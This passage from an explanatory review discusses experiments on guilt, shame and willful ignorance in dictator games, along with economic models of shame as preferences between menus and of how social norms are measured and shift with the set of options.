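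The formula predicts too many departures, however. Anyone who would give more than $1 out of guilt should prefer to leave with $9, but 26 of the 43 dictators who planned gifts in the ordinary games stayed. In the private game the recipient expects nothing, so nobody should give, but 13 of 24 did. A model in which shame is the only reason to share fails for the same reasons. Guilt or shame can explain why some people left, but those who stayed and gave must have had some other motive, such as goodwill or a dislike of inequality.

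Researchers can separate guilt of this kind from shame by changing what the recipient expects while leaving the choice visible. Early evidence favoured guilt. In an experiment Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy published in 2000, people who thought that others expected more also gave more. But a person who is about to give half may assume that everyone, including the recipient, regards half as normal. Her plan to give half would then be the cause of her belief about what the recipient expects.

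Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and two colleagues dealt with this problem in *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010) by asking recipients what they expected and telling the dictators, who no longer had to guess. The relationship between expectations and gifts almost disappeared. Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner offered an explanation in *Surprising Gifts* (2015). They found that some dictators gave more when recipients expected more, but others gave less, as if they enjoyed exceeding low expectations, so the two reactions partly cancelled out in the average.

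Evidence also comes from a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who can return some of it or keep it. Li and Cox, in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, compared two versions with identical payoffs and found that more people kept the money when the first player could not tell that they had betrayed him. They suggest that people care how much a betrayal hurts the other player. Shame would also produce this result, since a player whose betrayal goes undetected is not exposed.

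These experiments give more evidence that dictators care what the recipient knows than that they care how much he expects. Hiding the game or the betrayal from him has a clear effect, but changing his expectations has no consistent effect. A more direct test would offer the $9 exit to dictators who know that their recipients expect nothing. These dictators would have no disappointment to prevent, so if they still paid to leave, shame would be the better explanation.

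### Not wanting to know

People also avoid learning facts even when nobody else would know they had learned them. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) reported an experiment in which dictators chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the ordinary version, they knew that the allocations were (6,1) and (5,5). In the hidden version, a coin toss determined whether the allocations were these or (6,5) and (5,1), in which case taking $6 was better for both people. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button, free of charge.

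Grossman and Hua's (2025) review of this research, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, reports that 44% of the dictators did not click. In the ordinary version, 74% chose (5,5), but only 37% did in the hidden version when the same two allocations were at stake.

A dictator who doesn't look can reasonably take the $6, because the recipient gets $3 on average from either option. The puzzle is why she doesn't look, since a dictator who would choose (5,5) over (6,1) can only gain by looking. She can then give up a dollar only when it helps the recipient. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, this applies to anyone whose dislike of being ahead, *b*, is above 0.2. Judging by the ordinary version, about three-quarters of the dictators should have looked, but little more than half did.

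Some dictators may have skipped the extra click because it was a nuisance. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed this explanation by having dictators open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the recipient's payoffs. They also arranged the payments so that neither the recipients nor the experimenters could link a choice to a person. With full information, 78% chose (5,5), but when the recipient's payoff was hidden, only 22% did. About half chose not to look, and all of them took the $6. The percentages are rough because there were only 27 dictators in total, but they are close to those in the original experiment.

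Nobody could tell whether a particular dictator had looked, so staying ignorant did not help her reputation. If she cared only about what others thought, she could have opened the revealing folder, taken the $6 anyway and looked no worse. But ignorance could protect her opinion of herself, because she never had to knowingly take an extra $1 at a cost of $4 to someone else. In economists' usage, that motive is closer to guilt than to shame.

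Two experiments by Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele support this reading. Many people looked at the recipient's payoff only after making their decision, so indifference cannot explain why they had not looked earlier. Some others paid to remain ignorant.

Ignorance can also protect a person's social image. Grossman and Hua describe work by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber showing that people may receive less blame for a harmful choice if they did not know its consequences. So when others can see whether they looked, people may avoid information out of shame as well as guilt.

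The basic result is robust. In the 14 studies for which Grossman and Hua found figures, 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant, although the rate ranged from 16% to 73%. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 56 comparisons involving 6,531 participants. It estimates that 40% avoid the information, and that being able to avoid it lowers the rate of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

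However, small design details matter a lot. In a 2014 experiment, Grossman found that ignorance was most common when people stayed ignorant by doing nothing, and least common when they had to act to avoid seeing the payoffs. An excuse may be less convincing when people have to go out of their way to get it, but people also stick with defaults out of inattention.

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tested how much of this ignorance is about protecting one's image. They had the same people make three kinds of decision. In one, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another they divided it between two charities, with nothing at stake for themselves, and had to choose between a fairer allocation and a larger total. In the last they also gave to charities, but one option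 was plainly better. Each decision came in a version with all payoffs visible and a version in which participants could leave some hidden.

When their own money was at stake, 22.5% of participants chose to stay ignorant, compared with 20.4% when they had to weigh one charity against another and 13.5% when one option was plainly better. The opportunity to stay ignorant shifted choices by about 12 percentage points in each of the first two cases. Someone dividing money between two charities cannot be hiding selfishness, so the similar shift there suggests that some people just want to avoid a difficult trade-off.

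Based on each person's pattern of choices, tho Pesch and colleagues attribute about 41% of the ignorance in the self-or-charity decision to people who avoided information only when their own money was involved. But 43% of these people also chose selfishly with full information, so they didn't need ignorance as an excuse. Another third of the ignorance came from people who left payoffs hidden in all three decisions, probably because they weren't paying much attention. So people do sometimes avoid information to protect their self-image, but treating all ignorance as an attempt to avoid guilt overstates how often this happens.

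### Guilt and shame in 20 countries

*Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025) summarises a much larger experiment that Molho ran with Ivan Soraperra, Jonathan Schulz and Shaul Shalvi. The 7,978 participants, about 400 in each of 20 countries, chose between a selfish and a prosocial allocation. Some chose in private with full information. Others also chose in private but could avoid learning how their choice affected the other person. The rest had full information and knew that the researchers would publish their choice online for all participants to see.

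Molho and her colleagues attribute the difference between the two private settings to guilt, since ignorance lets a person avoid the discomfort of knowingly being selfish. When participants have full information, the private and public settings differ only in the audience, so the researchers attribute the difference in choices to shame. They used a questionnaire about imagined offences, such as lying or damaging property, to measure whether each participant was more prone to guilt or to shame.

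*Guilt makes us more prosocial* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports that 60% of people made the prosocial choice when they had full information, compared with 41% when they could stay ignorant. The rate fell in every country, and information made more difference to people more prone to guilt. Publishing the choice had almost no effect, even among people prone to shame. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the effect fell within the range the researchers had defined as negligible.

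With nearly 8,000 participants, this null result is hard to attribute to chance. It is strong evidence against the idea that people share with strangers because other strangers might see what they do. The evidence for guilt is less clear. The fall from 60% to 41% may partly reflect inattention and a dislike of trade-offs, as in the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues. Guilt-prone people responded more strongly, which suggests that guilt explains some of the fall, but doesn't show how much.

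The test of shame was also mild, because the published choices appeared under pseudonyms. Molho acknowledges that people may care more about an audience that can remember what they did and act on it. Consistent with this, Regner (2021) found in *What's Behind Image?* that people more prone to shame gave more when a third person learned their choice and could identify them. Guilt-prone people gave more in the ordinary version of his experiment, but not when they had an excuse for being selfish.

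Anonymity cannot fully reconcile the 20-country study with the exit experiments, since Dana and colleagues' dictators were also anonymous and a third of them still paid to leave. But those dictators paid to keep the game secret from the recipient, who stood to lose by their choice, whereas publication in the 20-country study added an audience of bystanders. A dictator may be ashamed if the recipient knows that someone kept his share, yet not care whether other participants know. The study therefore weakens the view that any audience produces shame, but it does not test whether people would pay to keep the recipient from finding out.

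The exit experiments test this, and they show that a sizeable minority would still share if nobody could find out. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular dictator is ashamed, because someone who leaves the ordinary game might have left the private one too. Dana and colleagues put different people in the two games, so they could compare only the rates at which people left.

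## How can shame be written as a preference between menus?

Anyone who pays to leave a dictator game is choosing between menus. If she stays, she can pick any division of the $10, and if she leaves, her only option is (9,0). Dillenberger and Sadowski built a model of shame on this observation in *Ashamed to be Selfish* (2008) and published a revised version in 2012. They use "shame" for whatever makes a person choose differently when the recipient is watching.

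The model has two stages. First the dictator picks a menu of allocations, unseen by the recipient. Then she picks an allocation from that menu, and the recipient sees both the allocation and the menu, though he may never learn who she is. She can feel shame only in the second stage, but she anticipates it in the first, so her preferences between menus show how much she would give up to avoid it.

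Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer introduced preferences of this kind in 2001 to study temptation, which can lead a dieter to prefer a restaurant that serves no desserts. Dillenberger and Sadowski's dictator also wants some options removed, but in her case they are the generous ones.

### What a menu is worth

The value of a menu A to the dictator is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) − g(x, max over y in A of n(y))].

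Here x is the allocation she picks, and y is any allocation she could have picked. The first term, u(x), is what x is worth to her in private. If a menu contains only x, she has no choice to be ashamed of, so the menu is worth u(x).

Her norm, n, assigns higher numbers to allocations she considers fairer. The inner maximum is the highest norm value on the menu. Her shame, g, depends on that value and on the allocation she picks. It is zero if she picks the fairest allocation, and making the fairest alternative fairer can only increase it. She picks the allocation with the highest private value minus shame, and that difference is the value of the menu.

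In the 2008 version, u depends only on the dictator's own payoff, so she would never give anything in private. The 2012 version, as presented in Saito's *Impure Altruism and Impure Selfishness* (2015), lets u depend on both payoffs, so a dictator can have some private goodwill as well as shame. Without that goodwill, the model could not fit the people who gave money to recipients who would never know there had been a giver.

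For example, let u(x) = 2x1 and n(x) = (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1), where x1 is the dictator's payoff and x2 is the recipient's. Shame is the norm value n of the fairest allocation minus the norm value of the allocation the dictator picks. In a $10 game with whole-dollar gifts, the fairest allocation is the equal split, which has a norm value of 36.

| Allocation | Private value | Norm value | Shame | Private value minus shame |
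|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | 20 | 11 | 25 | −5 |
| (9,1) | 18 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| (8,2) | 16 | 27 | 9 | 7 |
| (7,3) | 14 | 32 | 4 | 10 |
| (6,4) | 12 | 35 | 1 | 11 |
| (5,5) | 10 | 36 | 0 | 10 |

If she stayed, she would pick (6,4) and feel shame of 1, so she values the menu at 11. Leaving with (9,0) is worth 18, so she leaves. Of the 7 units she would lose by staying, only 1 is shame. The other 6 are the value of the $3 she would give up, by taking (6,4) instead of (9,0), to keep her shame small.

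This dictator would leave for any sum above $5.50, much less than the average participant asked for in the experiment by Broberg and colleagues.

### How an unwanted option makes a menu worse

Dillenberger and Sadowski derive the formula from axioms, which are assumptions about how a person ranks menus and allocations. In the 2008 version, one axiom is that she ranks single-allocation menus only by her own payoff. Those menus leave her no choice, so the ranking shows what she wants when shame plays no part.

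The most important axiom concerns what happens when two menus merge. If the dictator likes menu A at least as much as menu B, and she is selfish or inequity-averse, she is indifferent between A and the merged menu. Dillenberger and Sadowski assume only that the merged menu is no better than A, so it may be worse. In the example, {(10,0)} is worth 20 and {(5,5)} is worth 10, but {(10,0),(5,5)} is worth only 10. The dictator could still keep everything, but she would then feel shame of 25.

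A further condition keeps such effects consistent. If the decision-maker prefers menu A to menu B, and adding B's options to some larger menu containing A would make that menu worse, then adding them to A must also make A worse. An unchosen option that causes shame therefore still causes it when other options are removed from the menu.

We can infer the norm from these preferences, because if adding allocation y to some menu containing x makes that menu worse, y must be fairer than x. Adding (5,5) to {(6,4)} lowers the menu's value from 12 to 11, so the equal split is fairer than (6,4). Adding (6,4) to {(5,5)} raises the value from 10 to 11, because the dictator gains an option she wants.

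The phrase "some menu" is needed because a fairer allocation may also pay the dictator more. Adding (6,6) to {(5,5)} makes the menu better for the dictator, although (6,6) is fairer. An experimenter can show that (6,6) is fairer by adding it to a menu that also contains a very selfish option. The menu {(5,5),(25,0)} is worth 40 to the dictator, who takes the 25 and feels shame of 10. Adding (6,6) does not change her choice, but it raises her shame to 23 and lowers the menu's value to 27.

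Dillenberger and Sadowski also restrict what the norm can be. The dictator must be able to rank allocations consistently by fairness, and a large enough increase in one person's payoff must always make up for a reduction in the other's. Their Pareto axiom requires that giving more to one person and no less to the other makes an allocation fairer.

This last requirement is controversial, because it means that giving one person a million and the other 6 is fairer than giving each of them 5. Dillenberger and Sadowski reply that people who object are imagining that the million could be shared. If it could, sharing it would be another option on the menu, and both allocations would look unfair in comparison.

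The Pareto axiom excludes a norm that values equality alone. With the norm in the example, a dictator choosing from {(5,5),(4,9)} would be ashamed to take the equal split, because (4,9) has a norm value of 50. She picks (4,9), which is worth 8 to her, while (5,5) is worth 10 − 14 = −4 after subtracting 14 for shame. A person with Fehr-Schmidt preferences would always pick (5,5), because it gives her more money and both people get the same amount.

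### Why the norm is a product

The multiplication in (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) comes from a further axiom, under which the contribution of one person's gain to fairness doesn't depend on how much the other person has. Raising either the dictator's or the recipient's payoff from 1 to 3 doubles the norm value, whatever the other person gets.

With this axiom, the norm can always be written as a product of two factors, one that increases with the dictator's payoff and one that increases with the recipient's. John Nash used a similar product in his 1950 solution to bargaining problems, in which two bargainers settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement. Dillenberger and Sadowski's dictator therefore judges allocations as if asking what she and the recipient would have agreed to if he could bargain. On this interpretation, she is ashamed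 of exploiting a power that she happens to have and he doesn't.

Another justification they offer is that she can't tell whether a dollar means more to the recipient than to her. Doubling the scale of his utility would double every product and leave the ranking unchanged, but it could change a ranking by the sum of their utilities. Marco Mariotti showed in 1997 that Nash's solution is the only criterion that respects the Pareto principle and treats both people symmetrically on every such scale.

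Adding 1 to each payoff makes the norm satisfy the Pareto axiom. Under the plain product x1·x2, every allocation that leaves someone with nothing would have a norm value of zero, so the dictator would consider (10,0) no fairer than (1,0). In the bargaining interpretation, the added 1 means that each person would lose a dollar if they failed to agree.

The axioms don't establish that anyone thinks in terms of bargaining, though the story is appealing. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking, so one could equally describe the dictator as adding two utilities. The axioms also don't imply that an equal split is fairest. The norm (x1 + 1)²(x2 + 1) satisfies them too, and in the $10 game it makes (7,3) the fairest division. Dillenberger and Sadowski suggest an optional symmetry axiom that rules this out by making (7,3) and (3,7) equally fair. They consider it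 reasonable when the players are anonymous, because the norm then can't depend on who they are.

### What choices from a menu cannot reveal

When shame is a simple difference in norm values, the formula separates into two parts:

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + n(x)] − max over y in A of n(y).

The second part depends only on the menu, so it lowers the value of every allocation in it equally and can't affect her choice. She picks whatever maximises u(x) + n(x), which in the example is 2x1 + (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1). This increases with both payoffs, as an altruist's utility would.

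A real altruist with that utility would pick the same allocation as the shame-averse dictator from every menu. But they behave differently when the experimenter lets them leave the $10 game with (9,0). The altruist values staying at 47 and leaving at 28, so she stays and gives $4. The shame-averse dictator leaves because she values staying at 11 and leaving at 18.

So a dictator whose choices are perfectly consistent may still be giving only out of shame. The weight that economists estimate dictators place on the recipient's payoff could likewise reflect goodwill, shame or both.

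Shame can be mistaken for altruism only if it has this simple form. Suppose instead that shame is the squared difference in norm values, divided by 100. From {(10,0),(8,2)}, the dictator keeps everything, because (10,0) is worth 20 − 2.56 = 17.44 and (8,2) is worth 16. If the experimenter adds (5,5), the value of (10,0) falls to 13.75 and that of (8,2) to 15.19, so she switches to (8,2). An ordinary altruist would never switch from one allocation to another because of a third that she doesn't pick.

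Dillenberger and Sadowski identify the additional axioms that give shame its simple form. They treat the main one, which they call Consistency, as something to test, because if it fails, choices from menus should be enough to distinguish shame from altruism. They don't argue that Consistency is reasonable or realistic.

### Temptation and pride

A dictator may have reasons besides shame for caring about options she doesn't pick. Saito's model adds two of them, pride and temptation. For one recipient, and a dictator who values money in proportion to its amount, the value of picking x from a menu is

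αx1 + x2 + pα(M1 − x1) − s(M2 − x2).

M1 is the most she could have taken for herself, and M2 is the most the recipient could have received. The first two terms represent her private preferences, and a higher α makes her more selfish. The number s measures her shame at what the recipient missed. If p is positive, she takes pride in the money she gave up, and if p is negative, she struggles to give it up, which Saito calls the temptation to act selfishly.

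For example, with the menu {(10,0),(5,5)}, α = 0.8 and s = 0, (10,0) is worth 8 to her in private and (5,5) is worth 9, so she would rather share. If p is −0.5, resisting the 10 lowers the value of sharing by 2, to 7, so she keeps the money. She would prefer the menu {(5,5)}, which keeps her from giving in. If p is +0.5, sharing is worth 11, and she wants (10,0) on the menu so that she can turn it down.

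Dillenberger and Sadowski's model excludes this kind of pride, because an unchosen option can never improve a menu. Its method for revealing the norm also works only if shame is the sole reason for wanting an option removed. If someone prefers {(5,5)} to {(10,0),(5,5)} because (10,0) would tempt her, the method wrongly implies that she considers (10,0) the fairer allocation.

Temptation may well matter in practice. Saito cites an experiment by Jawwad Noor and Linxia Ren in which dictators gave 65% of the money when payment was a month away and 38% when it was immediate.

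Saito's model can also explain which dictators leave. He reports that in the exit experiments, people who gave little or a lot tended to play, while those in between tended to leave. The model reproduces this pattern in an example where each payoff in his formula is replaced with its square root, s is 1, p is 0, and each dictator is offered $9 to leave a $10 game. A dictator with α = 1 stays and gives $8, because she wants the recipient to have the money. One with α = 20 stays and gives about 10 cents, because the extra dollar matters more to her than the shame. One with α = 3 would give about $3.10 if she had to play, but she leaves. To get the general pattern, the model needs an assumption about how shame and selfishness are related. Saito assumes they are unrelated and leaves this for future studies to check.

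An experimenter who observed enough choices between menus could determine Saito's α, p and s exactly, whereas Dillenberger and Sadowski's g and n are not unique. Saito gets this precision from a rigid formula, in which an unpicked option can never change what the dictator picks and she can't dislike inequality as such. The number p combines pride and temptation, so only their net effect can be observed. Oddly, a dictator who splits $10 equally is still ashamed of the $5 she kept, because the recipient could have received everything.

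In *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to Be Selfish* (Evren and Minardi, 2017), the only emotion is pleasant. The giver enjoys a good deed that costs her something, partly because it improves her image. Since the deed costs her something only if she could have been more selfish, she values {(10,0),(5,5)} above {(5,5)} even if she always chooses (5,5). Adding an option never makes her worse off, so she would not pay to leave a dictator game. This differs from James Andreoni's older model of warm glow, in which people enjoy giving even if nobody knows about it.

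*Social Image Concern and Reference Point Formation* (Hashidate, 2021) extends Saito's model. The dictator still compares payoffs with a reference point, but weaker axioms allow her choices to reverse when the menu changes. Hashidate also uses the model to describe when concern for one's image can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other.

### What other people do

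In all these models, the dictator could feel the same shame whether or not other people usually share. Saruya and Yagasaki (2025), in *Norms and Emotions*, instead let her compare her choice with what she thinks most people would pick from the same menu. If w measures how admirable an allocation is and c is the one she thinks most common, the value of picking x is

u(x) − max(w(c) − w(x), 0) + β·max(w(x) − w(c), 0).

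She feels shame if her choice is less admirable than the common one and pride if it is more admirable. If β is below 1, shame affects her more strongly than pride.

Consider {(10,0),(5,5)} again, with u(x) = 2x1 and the norm values from the earlier example as w. If she thinks most people share, keeping the money is worth 20 − 25 = −5 and sharing is worth 10. She shares, but she would have preferred the menu {(10,0)}. If she thinks most people keep the money, keeping it brings no shame and is worth 20, while sharing is worth 10 + 25β. With β = 0.3, sharing is worth 17.5, so she keeps everything and has no reason to avoid the choice. With β = 0.5, sharing is worth 22.5, so she shares out of pride and would pay to have the option of sharing.

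News of other people's generosity can therefore increase giving among those already committed to playing and discourage others from joining. Saruya and Yagasaki cite an experiment, published by David Klinowski in 2021, in which people gave more if they learned of a large donation after joining, but were less likely to join if they learned of it before deciding.

Saruya and Yagasaki's model also allows a choice reversal that Dillenberger and Sadowski's excludes. Suppose someone believes that most people donate nothing but that most donors give $100. If she must give $10 or $100, she gives $100 to avoid shame. If she may also give nothing, she can take pride in giving $10. In Dillenberger and Sadowski's model, adding the option to give nothing couldn't cause this switch, because $100 would still be the fairest option. If the common choice is always the most admired one, pride disappears and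 Saruya and Yagasaki's formula becomes the simple-difference version of the earlier model.

The table compares the behaviour that each model allows. "Both" stands for the menu {(10,0),(5,5)}.

| Model | Prefers {(10,0)} to both | Prefers both to {(5,5)}, then picks (5,5) | Prefers {(5,5)} to both | An unpicked option can change her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillenberger and Sadowski | Yes | No | Only if she considers (10,0) fairer | Yes, unless shame is a simple difference |
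| Saito | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evren and Minardi | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hashidate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saruya and Yagasaki | Yes | Yes | Only if she considers (10,0) more admirable | Yes |

In Sarah Ridout's *A Model of Justification* (2020), which doesn't use preferences between menus, a person has a true preference but will pick an option only if it is the best on the menu by some standard she could defend. Suppose a selfish dictator is willing to defend either the largest total or the highest payoff for the worse-off person. From {(8,3),(6,4)}, she takes (8,3), which has the larger total. If the experimenter adds (2,12), which has the largest total of the three, she can no longer defend (8,3) and takes (6,4). Shame that isn't a simple difference can also produce such reversals, but a shame-averse person will do something shameful if it pays enough, while Ridout's dictator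 won't pick an allocation she can't defend for any amount of money.

### Can anyone observe a choice between menus?

Economists usually have records of what people chose from a menu, but not of which menu they would have preferred. This is a serious problem for a theory in which shame may be visible only in preferences between menus.

Some everyday behaviour reveals preferences between menus. Dillenberger and Sadowski mention people who cross the road to avoid a beggar, and the households that stayed away from the door when they expected a fundraiser behaved similarly. But each decision provides only one comparison. A dictator who takes $9 to leave shows that she prefers {(9,0)} to the $10 game, and perhaps that she feels shame, but not which division she thinks is fair. The eleven whole-dollar divisions of $10 form 55 pairs, so even if she ranks their fairness consistently, an experimenter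 would need many carefully chosen menus to recover her ranking.

The exit experiments also differ from the model in what the recipient learns. In the model, the recipient sees the menu that the dictator picked, even if it contains only (9,0). In the experiment by Dana and colleagues, recipients never knew that anyone else was involved, so a dictator might have left to hide the $9 as well as her decision. Dillenberger and Sadowski suggest telling recipients that another person received $9, to see whether dictators would still leave.

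Experimenters can, however, ask people directly to choose between menus. Hashidate, Kawamura and colleagues (2024), in *Impure motivations in social preferences*, did this in France and Japan, and also varied how public the later choice from the menu would be. They reasoned that guilt and shame should make people prefer smaller menus, and pride should make them prefer larger ones. These motives had a clear effect in both countries, and guilt and shame seemed to be stronger than pride. The results are good evidence that people do have preferences between menus, but a preference for a smaller menu could come from guilt as well as shame.

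Saruya and Yagasaki propose an approach that requires far less data. Researchers assume that the model is correct and use a few choices to diagnose the emotion. If someone picks (5,5) from {(10,0),(5,5)}, researchers can ask how she ranks that menu against each option alone. If she prefers the two-option menu to {(5,5)}, she takes pride in sharing. If she would rather have had {(10,0)}, she shared under social pressure and would have preferred to avoid the choice. The diagnosis is reliable only if the model is accurate.

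A harder problem is that the dictator may already feel emotions in the first stage, when she picks a menu. The recipient can't see this choice, but the dictator knows what she is doing, and in an experiment the researchers know too. Saito sets guilt aside because the dictator could feel it at this stage. In a laboratory experiment on preferences for redistribution, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) found that even choices between menus give a distorted measure of people's welfare, because what people prefer depends on the options in front of them. For example, a dictator might be happier with {(10,0)} but feel too guilty to ask for it. If she picks {(10,0),(5,5)} instead, an economist would wrongly conclude that the option to share doesn't make her worse off.

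## How are norms measured, and do they move with the menu?

Asking people what the norm is takes far less data than inferring it from their choices between menus, but they may give their own opinion or whatever answer makes them look good. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), addressed this problem by paying people for giving the same answers as other participants.

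### Paying people to agree

In one experiment, 199 people read a description of a dictator game and rated each action open to the dictator on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the experimenters picked one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. A rater who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money therefore has a better chance of earning the bonus if she calls it inappropriate when she expects the others to do so. This means the method measures the social norm as people perceive it, not their personal norms.

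Krupka and Weber scored the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and averaged them to get a norm value N for each action. They assumed that an action's utility to the dictator is

U = βx1 + γN,

where x1 is her own payoff, β is the weight she puts on money and γ is the weight she puts on the norm. In Fehr-Schmidt utility, only the payoffs matter. Here N belongs to the action, so the same allocation can be more or less appropriate depending on how she brings it about.

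One experiment compared how raters judged choices in two versions of a $10 dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with all the money. In the "bully" version, each person starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions offer the same eleven allocations, but raters judged taking more harshly than failing to give.

| Allocation | Norm value, standard version | Norm value, bully version |
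|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| (9,1) | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| (8,2) | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| (7,3) | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| (6,4) | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| (5,5) | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The bully version makes the in-between allocations look much worse, but (10,0) only slightly worse. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more dictators would split equally, and that those who didn't would be more likely to take everything. Another 106 people then each played one version for real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% split equally in the standard version and 37% in the bully version. Among those who kept more than half, 40% left the recipient nothing in the standard version and 52% in the bully version.

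Krupka and Weber estimated the weights with a logit model, in which people are more likely to choose an action with higher utility. They found β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. Moving from the worst possible rating to the best raises N by 2, so it is worth 2γ/β, or $5.66.

At these weights, each point of N is worth about $2.83. In the standard version, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.80 × 2.83, or $7.73, and the equal split is worth $7.46. In the bully version, keeping everything is worth $7.45 and the equal split $7.63. The average dictator's preference reverses, although the payoffs are the same in both versions.

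The $5.66 figure probably overstates the influence of norms, because the formula has no term for concern for the recipient. If some dictators share out of goodwill, their gifts are counted as norm-following. Carpenter and Robbett included both motives and found that people would give up only $0.80 to $1 to move from the worst rating to the best, although their experiment also used different choices and stakes.

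Krupka and Weber also collected ratings for the exit game of Lazear and colleagues. Raters gave leaving quietly with $10 a norm value of −0.07, compared with −0.82 for staying and keeping the $10. The payoffs are identical, but leaving breaks a much weaker norm, which helps explain why reluctant sharers leave.

*When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the ratings capture norms, using tipping and punctuality, for which norms are known to differ between countries. Foreign-born students in the United States gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country, so they were evidently reporting what they expected each group to think.

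### When dictators can take

The best-known evidence that giving depends on the menu is in List's (2007) *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. He gave each person $5 and the dictator another $5, which she could share with the recipient in steps of 50 cents. Other dictators could also take money from the recipient's $5. In a final version, both people first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

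| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Letting dictators take one dollar halved the share who gave, although they could still give any amount they could before. According to List, Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar effect in an experiment where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

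Fixed preferences over allocations cannot explain this, because a new option would never make someone with such preferences switch between the old ones. A dictator who gives $2 in the first version prefers (8,7) to (10,5). The option to take $1 adds only (11,4), so she would switch only to that allocation, and only if she preferred it to (8,7).

The usual models of inequity aversion and goodwill rule out even that switch. In these models, someone who gives up $2 to move from (10,5) to (8,7) also prefers (10,5) to (11,4), which is more unequal and leaves the recipient with less. The new option should therefore attract only people who would otherwise have given nothing, and about 71% should still have given. Only 35% did, a drop too large to attribute to chance even though the first group was small. List put different people in each group, so he could not observe anyone switching.

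Dillenberger and Sadowski's model of shame doesn't explain it either, because the option to take money leaves the fairest allocation on the menu unchanged.

A norm that changes with the menu can explain the result. Krupka and Weber had people rate the actions in List's first two versions. Giving nothing had a norm value of −0.75 when dictators could only give, but −0.26 when they could also take $1, since it was then no longer the most selfish option. Adding the option to take also made gifts of up to $1.50 more acceptable, but barely changed the ratings of gifts of $2.50 or more.

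Using List's data, Krupka and Weber estimated that dictators would pay $2.67 to move from the worst rating to the best. At that rate, the improved rating of giving nothing is worth about 65 cents. That may be enough to sway dictators who were already close to giving nothing. Others may take the dollar because it pays more than any of the original options.

### Can a theory predict the norm?

If researchers measure a new norm for every menu, they may be able to explain almost any behaviour afterwards. Krupka and Weber partly answer this objection. They collected ratings from people who had not made the choices, so the ratings could easily have moved in the wrong direction. They also used the weights from their own experiment to predict behaviour in the experiments by Lazear and colleagues and by List. They correctly predicted the main changes between versions, but predicted too much fair behaviour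 in List's $5 games.

Even so, the method yields no predictions about a menu until someone has rated it. Two theories are meant to solve this problem by calculating the standard from the menu itself.

James Cox and co-authors, including List, propose that a dictator judges allocations against a moral reference point. This point depends on what each person starts with and on each person's minimum, which is what they are left with when the other gets as much as the menu allows. In List's first version, the recipient's minimum is $5. The option to take $1 lowers it to $4, and the option to take $5 lowers it to zero, while the dictator's own minimum stays at $5. The dictator's reference point therefore becomes less favourable to the recipient, so she gives less.

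This theory is more restrictive than one that measures the norm again for each menu. If a new option changes neither person's minimum, the dictator should either stick with her original choice or switch to the new option. An experimenter could refute the theory by adding such an option and finding that people switch from one old option to another.

Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov derive norms from the dissatisfaction that each allocation would cause. For each allocation, they add up the differences between a person's payoff and every larger payoff she could have had from the menu. They do this for both people, and the allocation with the smallest combined total is the most appropriate.

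In List's first version, a dictator who gives nothing has no cause for dissatisfaction, but the recipient could have had 50 cents more, $1 more and so on up to $5 more, which adds up to $27.50. If the dictator gives $2.50, the total is $7.50 for each person, or $15 together, which is the lowest combined total of any option on the menu. The table shows what happens when the option to take $1 is added, with norm values rescaled so that the best allocation has a value of 1 and the worst has −1.

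| Action | Dissatisfaction, giving only | Norm value | Dissatisfaction, with option to take $1 | Norm value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take $1 | – | – | $38.50 | −1 |
| Give nothing | $27.50 | −1 | $28.50 | 0 |
| Give $2.50 | $15 | 1 | $18.50 | 1 |
| Give $5 | $27.50 | −1 | $33.50 | −0.5 |

The calculation correctly predicts that giving nothing becomes more acceptable, though raters' judgements changed by only about half as much as predicted. It is less accurate for very generous gifts. In this simple form, it predicts that giving everything away is as inappropriate as giving nothing, but people judge a dictator much less harshly for depriving herself than for depriving someone else. In Krupka and Weber's $10 game, raters' norm values were 0.18 for giving everything and −0.80 for giving nothing.

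List's experiment with earned money is a problem for both theories. The menu and the starting amounts were the same as when dictators could take up to $5 of unearned money, but 66% of dictators neither gave nor took. To explain this, a theory must also account for how people got their money.

### Who follows rules?

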